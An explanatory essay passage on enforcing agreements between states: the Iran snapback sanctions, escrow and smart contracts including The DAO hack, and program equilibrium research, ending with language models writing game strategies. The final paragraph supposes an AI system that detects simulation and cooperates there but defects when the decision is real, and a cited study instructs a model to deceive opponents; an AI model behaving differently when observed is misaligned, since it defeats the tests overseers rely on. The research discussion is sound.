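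On 19 September the Council rejected a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the deal and lost by the same margin. Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so the reversed veto did not affect either result. It did mean that the E3 did not have to pass a resolution of their own. The sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, according to the Reuters report *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (The Star, 2025).

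| | United States, 2020 | Britain, France and Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the deal | Left in 2018 | Still taking part |
| Votes in the Council to keep relief | None held | Two, both lost 4 to 9 |
| Reaction of other members | 13 of 15 called the move void | Russia and China led the objections |
| Response of UN officials | Took no action | Proposed experts to monitor the sanctions |

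### Three objections and no judge

Russia, China and Iran say that the second attempt was also void, mainly because the E3 skipped the dispute procedure. In *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Polyanskiy, 2025), Russia stated that the joint commission never met to consider the complaint of January 2020. The E3 answer that the deal's European coordinator acknowledged the referral the same day, that the parties then agreed to allow more time, and that the commission met on 26 February. The European record is more detailed. Still, the parties never formally closed the procedure, which was meant to last 35 days, and the E3 were relying on it more than five years later.

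Russia also argues that the E3 forfeited the right by breaking the deal themselves, because they went along with American sanctions and kept some of their own beyond October 2023, when the deal required them to lift more. Craft had rejected the same principle in 2020, when others used it against the United States. The British representative gave an answer close to Craft's, that the resolution requires only that a participant give notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance.

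The third objection is that if the snapback never took place, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which took the Iranian question off the Council's agenda. Russia and China have said so ever since. No court has ruled on the dispute, and the resolution names no body to decide whether a notification is valid. There is also no agreed threshold for a "significant" breach. The IAEA could measure the uranium, but each participant judged for itself whether a breach was significant and when to act on it.

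### Sanctions without a committee

Formally, the restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Software can confiscate a deposit automatically, but these measures need customs officers, banks and courts in some 190 countries to enforce them. They also need a Council committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations.

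Neither the committee nor the expert panel is functioning. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and could not meet, which the American representative blamed on Russia and China, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. In April the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel, and Russia and China rejected all of them, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension.

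The negotiators had reversed the veto only for the return of the sanctions. Renewing a panel takes an ordinary vote, which Russia and China can veto. Britain insists that the veto leaves the sanctions "fully in force" and binding on every member state. Russia and China do not accept that they are bound, and Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions and of buying Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine.

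How far other states comply is hard to establish, because the panel that would have monitored compliance never started work. In June 2026 France, Britain, the United States, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and three other countries called on all UN members to apply the sanctions in full, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026), which suggests that some members were not doing so. France has said it will study other ways of enforcing the sanctions. One possibility, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that several governments set up after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

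### What happened to inspections

Iran had stopped allowing the deal's extra inspections years before the snapback, but the IAEA still visited almost daily under Iran's older obligations. Those visits ended in June 2025, when the United States and Israel, which had never been a party to the deal, bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors lost access to the damaged plants two months before the E3 triggered the snapback, so it cannot have caused the loss, although it may have made Iran less willing to restore access.

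The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but no negotiations on Iran's nuclear work have followed. In November the IAEA reported that it could not verify the whereabouts or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or find 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that in the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

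Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described in Iraq, and Iran's fear of monitoring is much easier to understand after two rounds of bombing.

### Whether the threat worked

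Russian and European accounts agree that Iran broadly kept to its limits from January 2016, when the relief began, until the middle of 2019. The snapback was available throughout, so the threat of it may explain some of Iran's restraint. But Iran was also receiving the benefits of the deal for most of that time, and its restraint ended about a year after the United States took most of them away, even though the snapback's rules had not changed.

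An invented example shows why the same threat might stop working. Suppose sanctions relief is worth 10 to Iran and exceeding the limits is worth 4. If a snapback would take away all 10, Iran should comply as long as it thinks the chance of one is above 40%. But suppose American sanctions have already taken away 8. A snapback can then remove only the remaining 2, so even a certain one no longer deters a breach worth 4. The real values are unknown, but the example fits the order of events. A simpler explanation also fits, in which Iran complied because of the benefits and the threat added little. A single case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

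Critics say that automatic punishment also left too little room for compromise. Russia's Foreign Ministry said that the European move undermined efforts to negotiate, and China's representative warned that it could forfeit years of diplomacy "in one stroke". The design partly supports this criticism, because the snapback restored every lifted UN measure at once, whether Iran had a few tonnes too much heavy water or a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium. It was far too severe for the breaches of 2019, which may help explain why the E3 held back while the breaches grew. They could also use it only once, and they would lose the option if they did not use it before the expiry date.

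However, compromise was still possible during the thirty days. The Cairo agreement came twelve days after the notification, and the E3 proposed an extension, as did Russia and China, though the two groups disagreed about what Iran had to do first. The June bombing probably did more damage. In *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE*, the United Nations' video record of the second vote, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that the Americans had attacked in the middle of negotiations and called further talks with them "a pure dead end".

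The reversed veto may be a bigger obstacle to compromise now than it was in 2025. Guterres has outlined a settlement in which Iran could enrich uranium to 3.7% under strict verification, deal with its 60% stockpile and leave the Strait of Hormuz open to shipping, in exchange for phased sanctions relief. Yeni Şafak's *Guterres says Iran impasse likely to last, price 'extremely high'* reports that he thinks a long stalemate is more likely. Lifting the restored sanctions would require a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, so Iran cannot be sure that compliance would bring relief. Russia and China maintain that those sanctions are not in force.

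## Escrow and self-executing contracts

Sanctions like those on Iran work only if other governments enforce them after a breach. A penalty is easier to collect if the party has already handed it over. In an escrow, the parties give money or property to someone they both trust, who releases it once a stated condition holds. Under a January 1981 agreement with Iran, the United States moved frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, which was to release them only after Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran.

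The person or bank holding the money could still steal it, or give in to pressure from one side. A self-executing contract, usually called a smart contract, uses software to hold the money instead.

### From the vending machine to Ethereum

The programmer and legal scholar Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract". Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined it as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract", and hoped it would reduce the need for trusted intermediaries. In one of his examples, a buyer stops paying off a car loan, and the software gives control of the car's keys to the bank. Szabo saw that the software would need exceptions, since it would be "rude" to disable a car doing 75 on the freeway.

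In *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1997) called the vending machine the primitive ancestor of smart contracts. It sells goods at the displayed price without a shopkeeper. Its lock can be fairly weak, as long as the coins inside are worth less than the cost of breaking in.

A vending machine belongs to the vendor, so the customer has to trust it. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, has no single owner. It is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers keep and check. The encyclopedia entry *Smart Contracts* quotes Vitalik Buterin's 2014 definition of a smart contract as "essentially an automated agent that lives on the Ethereum network", with its own address and balance. Because a smart contract can hold money, it can act as the escrow agent.

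Suppose two states, A and B, agree not to build a certain missile for five years. Each sends a deposit to the contract. The contract takes effect only when both deposits have arrived, and otherwise returns any deposit it has received. Once it takes effect, neither state can withdraw its money. An agreed inspector sends the contract a signed report every three months. If a report states that A has built the missile, the code confiscates A's deposit. If five years pass without such a report, both states get their money back.

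The contract also has to specify where a confiscated deposit goes. If B receives A's money, B profits from a false accusation, so the code might destroy the money instead. The deposits also have to stay locked for some time after the five years end, or A could build the missile in the last month and collect its deposit before anyone noticed.

### How large a deposit has to be

Let *g* be what a party gains by cheating, *q* the chance that someone catches it, and *D* its deposit. If the cheater keeps its gain even when caught, it can expect *g* − *qD* from cheating. This is negative only if

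*D* > *g* / *q*

If cheating gains $100 million and inspectors catch it one time in five, the deposit must exceed $500 million to deter it. The deposit must exceed $200 million if they catch it half the time, and $2 billion if they catch it one time in twenty. If a cheater who is caught also loses the gain, the deposit *D* must exceed *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*, where *g* is the gain and *q* is the chance of being caught. This lowers the $500 million figure to $400 million.

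In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, Szabo warned that swapping audits for penalties is "not robust" when information is imperfect, even though the formula seems to let the parties save on inspections by making the deposits enormous. One difficulty is that nobody knows *q* exactly. If the real chance of detection is one in ten, a state that has deposited $500 million can still expect to make $50 million by cheating.

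Inspectors can also falsely accuse an honest state. If the chance of this is *f*, an honest state loses *fD* on average, and the deposit must exceed *g*/(*q* − *f*) to deter cheating. With *q* at 20% and *f* at 1%, that is $526 million, only slightly more than before. But if inspections are so rare that *q* is also 1%, an honest state is as likely to lose its deposit as a cheat, and no deposit is large enough to deter cheating.

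### When no deposit is enough

A deposit can solve some commitment problems. In the earlier example of a rising state, A could gain 2.8 by breaking the 60/40 split once it had grown stronger, and B was certain to notice. A deposit of 3, handed over while A still wanted a deal, would make A's promise credible. This works only if A's new strength doesn't let it take the deposit back.

Let *r* be the chance that a cheater recovers its confiscated deposit, perhaps by invading the country that holds it or by forcing the people who run the computers to change the record. The expected loss from cheating then falls to *q*(1 − *r*)*D*. If *r* is one half, the required deposit in the example rises from $500 million to $1 billion. If *r* is 1, no deposit is large enough. Szabo's rule for vending machines applies too, because a larger deposit gives people more reason to break in.

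A breach that brings lasting supremacy makes *r* close to 1, since a state that dominates the world can seize whatever it once deposited. Even a deposit locked beyond its reach would probably be too small. Suppose the cheater either wins supremacy, worth *V*, or is caught in time and gains nothing. The deposit must then exceed *V*(1 − *q*)/*q*, but no state can deposit more than its whole wealth, *W*, so deterrence is possible only if *q* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *W*). If supremacy is worth ten times what the state owns, inspectors have to catch more than about 91% of attempts. The required rate would be even higher in practice, because a real state could deposit only a small part of its wealth. Deposits are much better suited to breaches that bring a modest gain and leave the cheater as one power among several.

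### The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was a venture capital fund run by code, in the form of contracts on Ethereum, with no directors or staff. In 2016 investors put in more than $150 million, paying in ether, Ethereum's currency, and receiving tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. Within weeks, someone had drained a third of the money. Morris (2016) reported in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* that, according to the fund's website, no document could add to or modify the obligations in its code.

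On 17 June someone exploited a flaw in the way the code paid members who left the fund, and moved about 3.6 million ether into a separate account. This ether was worth about $76 million before the attack and $47 million a day later, because the price fell on the news. Developers had already proposed fixes for weaknesses of this kind, but members had not yet approved them. The fund's rules kept the money in the new account for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate a response.

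In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said they had studied the code, found a feature that rewarded members for leaving, and "rightfully claimed" the ether, and that taking it back would be a seizure. The fund's terms supported this reading, since they put the code above any description of what it was meant to do. But the investors had plainly not intended to give a third of their money to whoever found a mistake in the code.

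No official could return the money. A group of friendly hackers tried to steal it back, with partial success (Fortune, 2016). Ethereum's developers considered a "soft fork", a software change that would have frozen the disputed ether, until researchers pointed out on the blog Hacking Distributed (*Posts from June 2016*) that it would expose the network to a new kind of attack. That left a "hard fork", which would rewrite the record and be incompatible with the old software.

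Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that no single entity, including the foundation, could make this decision. The developers would let an online poll of ether holders set the default in Geth, a widely used version of the software. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% support for the fork but did not give the turnout, so the figure may not represent holders in general.

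The fork took place on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. Roughly 85% of miners, whose computers added transactions to the record, adopted the new version. In 2026 DL News reported that about 75,000 ether still unclaimed, by then worth more than $220 million, would pay for work on Ethereum's security.

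A minority kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic, and the attacker's withdrawal stood on that chain. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence adopted the principle that "code is law". It called the poll unrepresentative and complained that the foundation had first described the poll as unofficial. It also asked who was entitled to say what was right in a global community with many different laws and beliefs. Ethereum Classic was still running in November 2026, on about 500 computers.

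### Who had the last word

The people who chose which software to run had final authority over The DAO's money. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* uses Buterin's term for them, Ethereum's "social layer". Some had far more influence than others. A few developers wrote the fork and decided that a poll would set Geth's default, and the foundation then backed the new chain, as Buterin announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016). But nobody could force the minority to follow, so this was not a small-scale singleton.

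The split was fairly painless because a digital record can be copied. Anyone who owned ether before the fork owned coins on both chains afterwards. States that disagreed about a confiscated deposit of dollars or gold could also keep two records, but only one side could have the deposit.

The fork also makes automatic penalties less credible than they look. The DAO had attracted nearly 14% of all ether, so many of the people deciding whether to reverse the loss had money at stake or cared about someone who did. A great power about to lose a huge deposit would have many ways to press for a reversal. But a system that could never reverse anything would make every mistake permanent, and few governments would trust it with much money.

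### What code cannot see

Ethereum itself has relied on deposits since 2022, when it replaced its miners with a system called proof of stake, according to a preface later added to Ethereum's *A Next-Generation Smart Contract and Decentralized Application Platform* (2014). The people who confirm transactions lock up ether and lose some of it if they sign two conflicting versions of the record. The code can enforce this rule because both signatures are data, and together they prove the breach.

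A self-executing contract has no way to detect whether A has built a missile, so it has to rely on outside reports. Programmers call the source of such reports an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one that both sides can trust is the oracle problem. In the missile agreement, the inspector is the oracle. With $500 million at stake, A would gain by bribing the inspector with any smaller sum for a clean report. The contract could require reports from three out of five inspectors, which makes bribery harder, but governments might still put pressure on inspectors from their own countries.

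Economists distinguish between what the parties to a contract can observe and what they can prove to an outsider, and Szabo says a good contract must allow both. American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar, but no photograph could prove what it was for. A self-executing treaty would therefore need conditions that an inspector can measure, such as "uranium enriched above 3.67%". A condition such as "significant non-performance" would require the oracle to make the political judgement that the code was supposed to avoid.

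Even a perfect oracle would not help with events that nobody foresaw. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation, and almost any contract that lasts for years is incomplete. A judge can fill a gap by asking what the parties intended, but software has no such step. The DAO's code carried out the attacker's withdrawal as it would have anyone else's.

For this reason, a lawyer writing on Hacking Distributed in June 2016 argued that smart contracts need "escape hatches". One kind is a delay before money moves, like the one that delayed the attacker. Another is a panel that can stop the contract in an emergency, but then the panel makes the final decision and becomes the obvious target for pressure.

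Delays help only if people can agree on what to do in time. During the crisis, Szilágyi remarked in *DAO Wars* (2016) on how much debate it took to reach a consensus. The Fortune opinion piece *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) predicts that AI will find flaws in contracts faster than people can fix them. It still proposes building a new DAO, arguing that engineering and security have improved. A contract holding a state's deposit would be a harsher test of those improvements, since the state's own intelligence agency could spend years looking for a flaw.

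### Letting a buyer inspect a secret

Escrow can also protect information. An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem. Japan faced a similar one in 1904, when explaining how it could win would have helped Russia stop it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents inspect the idea and negotiate over it inside a trusted execution environment. Some of the researchers work for firms that invest in or develop blockchain technology.

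A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the computer's owner cannot read or alter the code it runs. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip encrypts the program's memory, computes a fingerprint of its code, and signs the fingerprint with the key. A remote user can check the signature to confirm that the chip is running the agreed program. The user can then send the program secrets in a form that no other program can read, though both sides still have to trust the manufacturer.

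In the model, the seller knows what the idea is worth and the buyer does not. Suppose the idea is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, but 40 if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing and gets 40, and the buyer gets nothing. With protection, the seller's agent shows the whole idea to the buyer's agent, and the two sides split the extra 60 equally. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the buyer and a payment of 70 to the seller. If either refuses, it deletes everything, including what the buyer's agent learned about the idea.

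Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with secure hardware and agents that faithfully serve their owners, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium and both sides do better than without the technology. Both sides still benefit when the agents make moderate mistakes. The seller's agent rejects offers that are too low, and a cap on the buyer's budget limits overpayment. In one of their examples, the cap raises the largest error the buyer can tolerate from 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is the value of the best possible idea. But errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so half the deals in this version fall through.

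The proof holds only if companies would expect to lose more than they gain by stealing the secret. To protect a valuable secret, Stephenson and colleagues would split it among environments run by five companies, so that any three could reconstruct it. They estimate that three conspiring companies would have a 4.4% chance of being caught, and that each would then lose future business worth $7.5 billion. That business acts as a deposit. To deter theft, each company's third of the secret's value, multiplied by the 95.6% chance of escaping, must be less than 4.4% of $7.5 billion, so the secret can be worth at most about $1 billion. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and this limit is very sensitive to them. If the chance of detection were 50%, the limit would be $22.5 billion.

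A military secret could be worth far more than that to a rival state, which might also compel companies on its territory to cooperate. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that hackers periodically break into trusted execution environments, and that the hardware needs extra protection against anyone with physical access. A state that hosted the machines would have that access at any time.

Cryptography might make the hardware unnecessary by letting a seller prove selected facts about a secret without revealing the rest. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer may not know which facts to ask about. For example, a buyer who sees proof that something lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel may expect a forklift when the seller is offering an elephant. Even a single fact can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, confirming that a nuclear chain reaction worked would have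 helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

This last difficulty would remain for states even if the hardware were perfect. Suppose that in 1904 a Russian agent had examined Japan's war plans in such an environment and reported only that Japan had an even chance of winning. Russia would have learned that it was overlooking something and could have begun preparing. Russia would also have needed assurance that the plans were genuine and that the ships in them existed, which no processor could have checked.

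## Programs that read each other's code before they act

A deposit penalizes cheating only after it happens. Game theorists have studied a stronger commitment, in which each player hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program can then cooperate only if the other will too. A player who submits a program that cheats gains little, because the other program can respond to its code in the same move.

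In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for the stable outcomes of games in which each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code, and the two programs choose the moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The players may meet only once, so cooperation does not depend on reputation or fear of later retaliation.

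### Cooperating with a copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With Skyrms's payoffs for a single round, two players who submit this program get 2 each. If one of them submits a different program instead, the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had each described a program of this kind in the 1980s.

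This approach is fragile because the text of the two programs must match exactly. Critch (2016) observed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy breaks the cooperation, although a comment has no effect on what a program does. Programmers working separately in two countries would almost never write identical code. They could agree on the text beforehand, but then neither side could correct a mistake without the other.

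A looser test is easier to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

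Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem bound to get stuck because each needs proof that the other will cooperate. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, all of them got it wrong at first.

A proof system cannot, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true. According to Löb's theorem, it can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. In the argument that follows, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

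1. The code of each FairBot makes it cooperate if there is a proof that the other one cooperates.
2. A proof of P would prove that each of them cooperates. So if there is a proof of P, both cooperate, and P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the two programs' code and ordinary logic, so the proof system can prove the conclusion of step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

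This version assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. Critch proved that the argument still works if each program stops after checking every proof below a certain length, provided that both programs' limits are high enough. The limits don't have to be equal.

A small change to a program's design can turn mutual cooperation into mutual defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two of these programs with long enough searches defect against each other, even though the design looks more generous than FairBot. The five steps work equally well with "defect" in place of "cooperate", and this program defects when it proves that the other will. Critch and colleagues conclude that game theory is poorly prepared for such games, since the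 outcome of even one can surprise experts.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, so they designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

### Simulating the other program

A simpler approach is to simulate the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

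Suppose two of these programs meet and *e* is 10%. The first has a 10% chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise it simulates the second, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating outright and otherwise simulates the first, and so on. The chain ends when a program cooperates outright. Every level above then copies that cooperation, so the two programs always cooperate. The chain lasts 1/*e* runs on average, or ten here, and only about one chain in 200 lasts longer than 50.

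Against a constant defector, the program cooperates only with probability *e*. With Skyrms's payoffs and an *e* of 10%, the defector gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.2, less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating. The player who submitted Oesterheld's program averages 0.9, slightly less than the 1 from defecting. A smaller *e* reduces this loss but takes more computing, since an *e* of 1% means an average of 100 runs. A defector averages 1 + 2*e*, so *e* has to stay below one half to make cooperating the better choice.

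*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses Löb's theorem again to prove that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof that his program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and his program then either copies FairBot or cooperates outright. His program therefore cooperates if its cooperation is provable, which is the condition for applying Löb's theorem. Two governments could choose different designs from this family and still cooperate, whereas Tennenholtz's program defects against all of these designs.

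Simulation is harder with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if each program simulates two others 90% of the time, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the number can grow without end. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but may not show which player to punish. A program that sees player 2 defect cannot tell whether player 2 started it or was punishing player 3.

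Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates. All the branches therefore stop at a fixed depth, and a program can identify which one defected first. With a shared list, simulation can sustain almost every deal that is better for each player than being punished. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, simulation cannot sustain every deal that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

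### Too many stable deals

Tennenholtz also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. Any outcome that the players' strategies can produce can be reached in a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so do many lopsided deals. In one that Oesterheld described to Filan, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. The table gives the average payoffs from this deal and three others, using Skyrms's numbers.

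| Deal | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| A cooperates 60% of the time, B always | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| A cooperates 51% of the time, B always | 2.49 | 1.02 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 |

B accepts the lopsided deals because A's program defects against any program that does not. B would then get at most 1.

The same method makes extortion credible. In Fearon's example of two states disputing a prize, war would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3. A could submit a program that takes 0.69 of the prize and goes to war if B's program demands more than the remaining 0.31. B's best reply is to accept. A human leader might back down if B refused, since war would also do A serious harm, but the program would carry out the threat. B could just as well submit a program that left A with only 0.51. Readable programs can hold the two states to any split in Fearon's bargaining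 range, but they give the states no reason to choose a fair one.

### Races to commit first

If the players commit at different times, the first to commit can often choose the deal. Suppose two states are playing the game of Chicken over a fishing ground they both claim. If both give way, they share the ground and get 5 each. If only one insists, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they fight and get 0 each.

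A state that visibly commits to insisting will get 8, because the other state prefers 2 to 0. Each therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought through the consequences or read the other's program. It may even submit a program that insists regardless of what the other program contains, so that no threat can influence it. If both states rush to commit to insisting, they fight. This is a commitment race. More reliable commitments make it more dangerous, because the loser cannot hope that the winner is bluffing.

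*Boomerang*, an online essay, proposes slowing the race with a compulsory delay before commitments bind. At the end of the delay, each participant would confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others decided. Two states that had both committed to insisting would have time to notice and withdraw. The proposal would prevent only some of these collisions, and it depends on states using the protocol. A state with another way to bind itself immediately could still win the race.

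Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the original game would have turned out. The remedy does not require anyone to decide who should give way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) emphasises that one can sometimes find such a change without predicting which of several stable outcomes the players will reach.

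Finding one takes care. Suppose the two states agree to close the fishing ground for a year instead of fighting, and each values this at 1. Both prefer the closure to a fight, but it also makes insisting less risky. In the equilibrium where each state chooses at random, each insists 60% of the time and averages 3.2 in the original game, but insists 75% of the time and averages only 2.75 with the closure.

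*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) explains Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach, in which players have representatives play the game and change the payoffs those representatives pursue. In the fishing dispute, each state would tell its representative, which could be a program, to treat a closure as worth 0. The representatives would then face the original game and still insist 60% of the time. Both would insist in 36% of cases, which would now end in a closure instead of a fight, so each state would average 3.56.

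This relies on the representatives playing the new game as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalizes this assumption for games that have the same structure and no action that is always worse than another. Each state must also be able to check the other's instructions, because a state that secretly told its representative the truth about the closure could insist more often and gain at the other's expense.

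A different design uses programs that renegotiate. They work out what they would have done by default and, if the result is wasteful, switch to an outcome that is better for both. Neither design makes the bargain fairer, so a state that would have given way and received 2 can still end up with 2.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

So far the players have known each other's payoffs, but Fearon's other main cause of war is private information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let programs condition their disclosures, as well as their actions, on each other's code. In 1904, for example, a Japanese program could have revealed the country's war plans only if the Russian program's code would use them just to settle terms and could not pass them to the navy.

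DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. Under certain conditions, the players can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator. Efficient here means that even someone who knew all the players' secrets could not improve one player's position without harming another's. They also show how to write programs that come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. As with the other folk theorem, an efficient outcome can be very unequal.

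### Language models as players

For most of its history, this research consisted of theorems about short, human-written programs. Language models can now read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read them. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

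OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and strategy names from the code, and 84.2% after they also replaced the other names with random strings, so it was doing more than recognising famous strategies by name. Telling a smaller model, Mistral Small, to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%.

Imperfect reading can still support cooperation. Suppose a program uses a model to predict the other program's move in a single prisoner's dilemma and makes the same move. With Skyrms's payoffs, if the model is right 88% of the time about both cooperators and defectors, the other player averages 1.76 by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting. Cooperation is the better choice whenever the model is right more than 75% of the time. But the people who wrote the 239 strategies had little reason to mislead a reader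 of their code, while a rival state would have strong reasons to. The models were also less accurate on strategies that involved chance, as Oesterheld's does.

In a second experiment, the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for each coin it picks up, but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. The model was instructed either to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where that helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten rounds, and between rounds each player saw the other's last program and rewrote its own.

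All three types generally scored best against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive players did not score much higher than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, wholly cooperative and wholly deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, players that simply maximised their score replaced both other types.

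These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs analysed each other's code much less after the first round, when they relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy works in repeated games without any access to code, and it probably appears many times in Kimi K2's training data. A better test would have the models play a single round, so that they could cooperate safely only by reading each other's code.

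### From programs to states

Program equilibrium assumes that players can make binding commitments. The rules guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that runs, and that its choice takes effect. States would have to arrange both for themselves. A trusted execution environment might prove which program a chip was running, but not that an army would obey the chip. In the earlier example of a rising state, A and B cannot make binding commitments, so even if A's program specified the 60/40 split for all ten years, A could switch it off in the second year, and B would be too weak to stop it.

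Critch and colleagues hope the theory can still help explain human institutions, which are partly readable. One company can read another's bylaws, and a government can announce a rule such as never negotiating with terrorists. But officials interpret these rules and can make exceptions. A government can read another country's constitution, but it cannot run that country's government like a program to see what it would do.

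Anyone with a copy of a large neural network can run it, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Simulation avoids the need for proofs, but it works only if the simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation. An AI system that could detect this might cooperate in the simulation and defect when the decision was real. A military system would also act on live intelligence reports, which a rival could not reproduce in advance.

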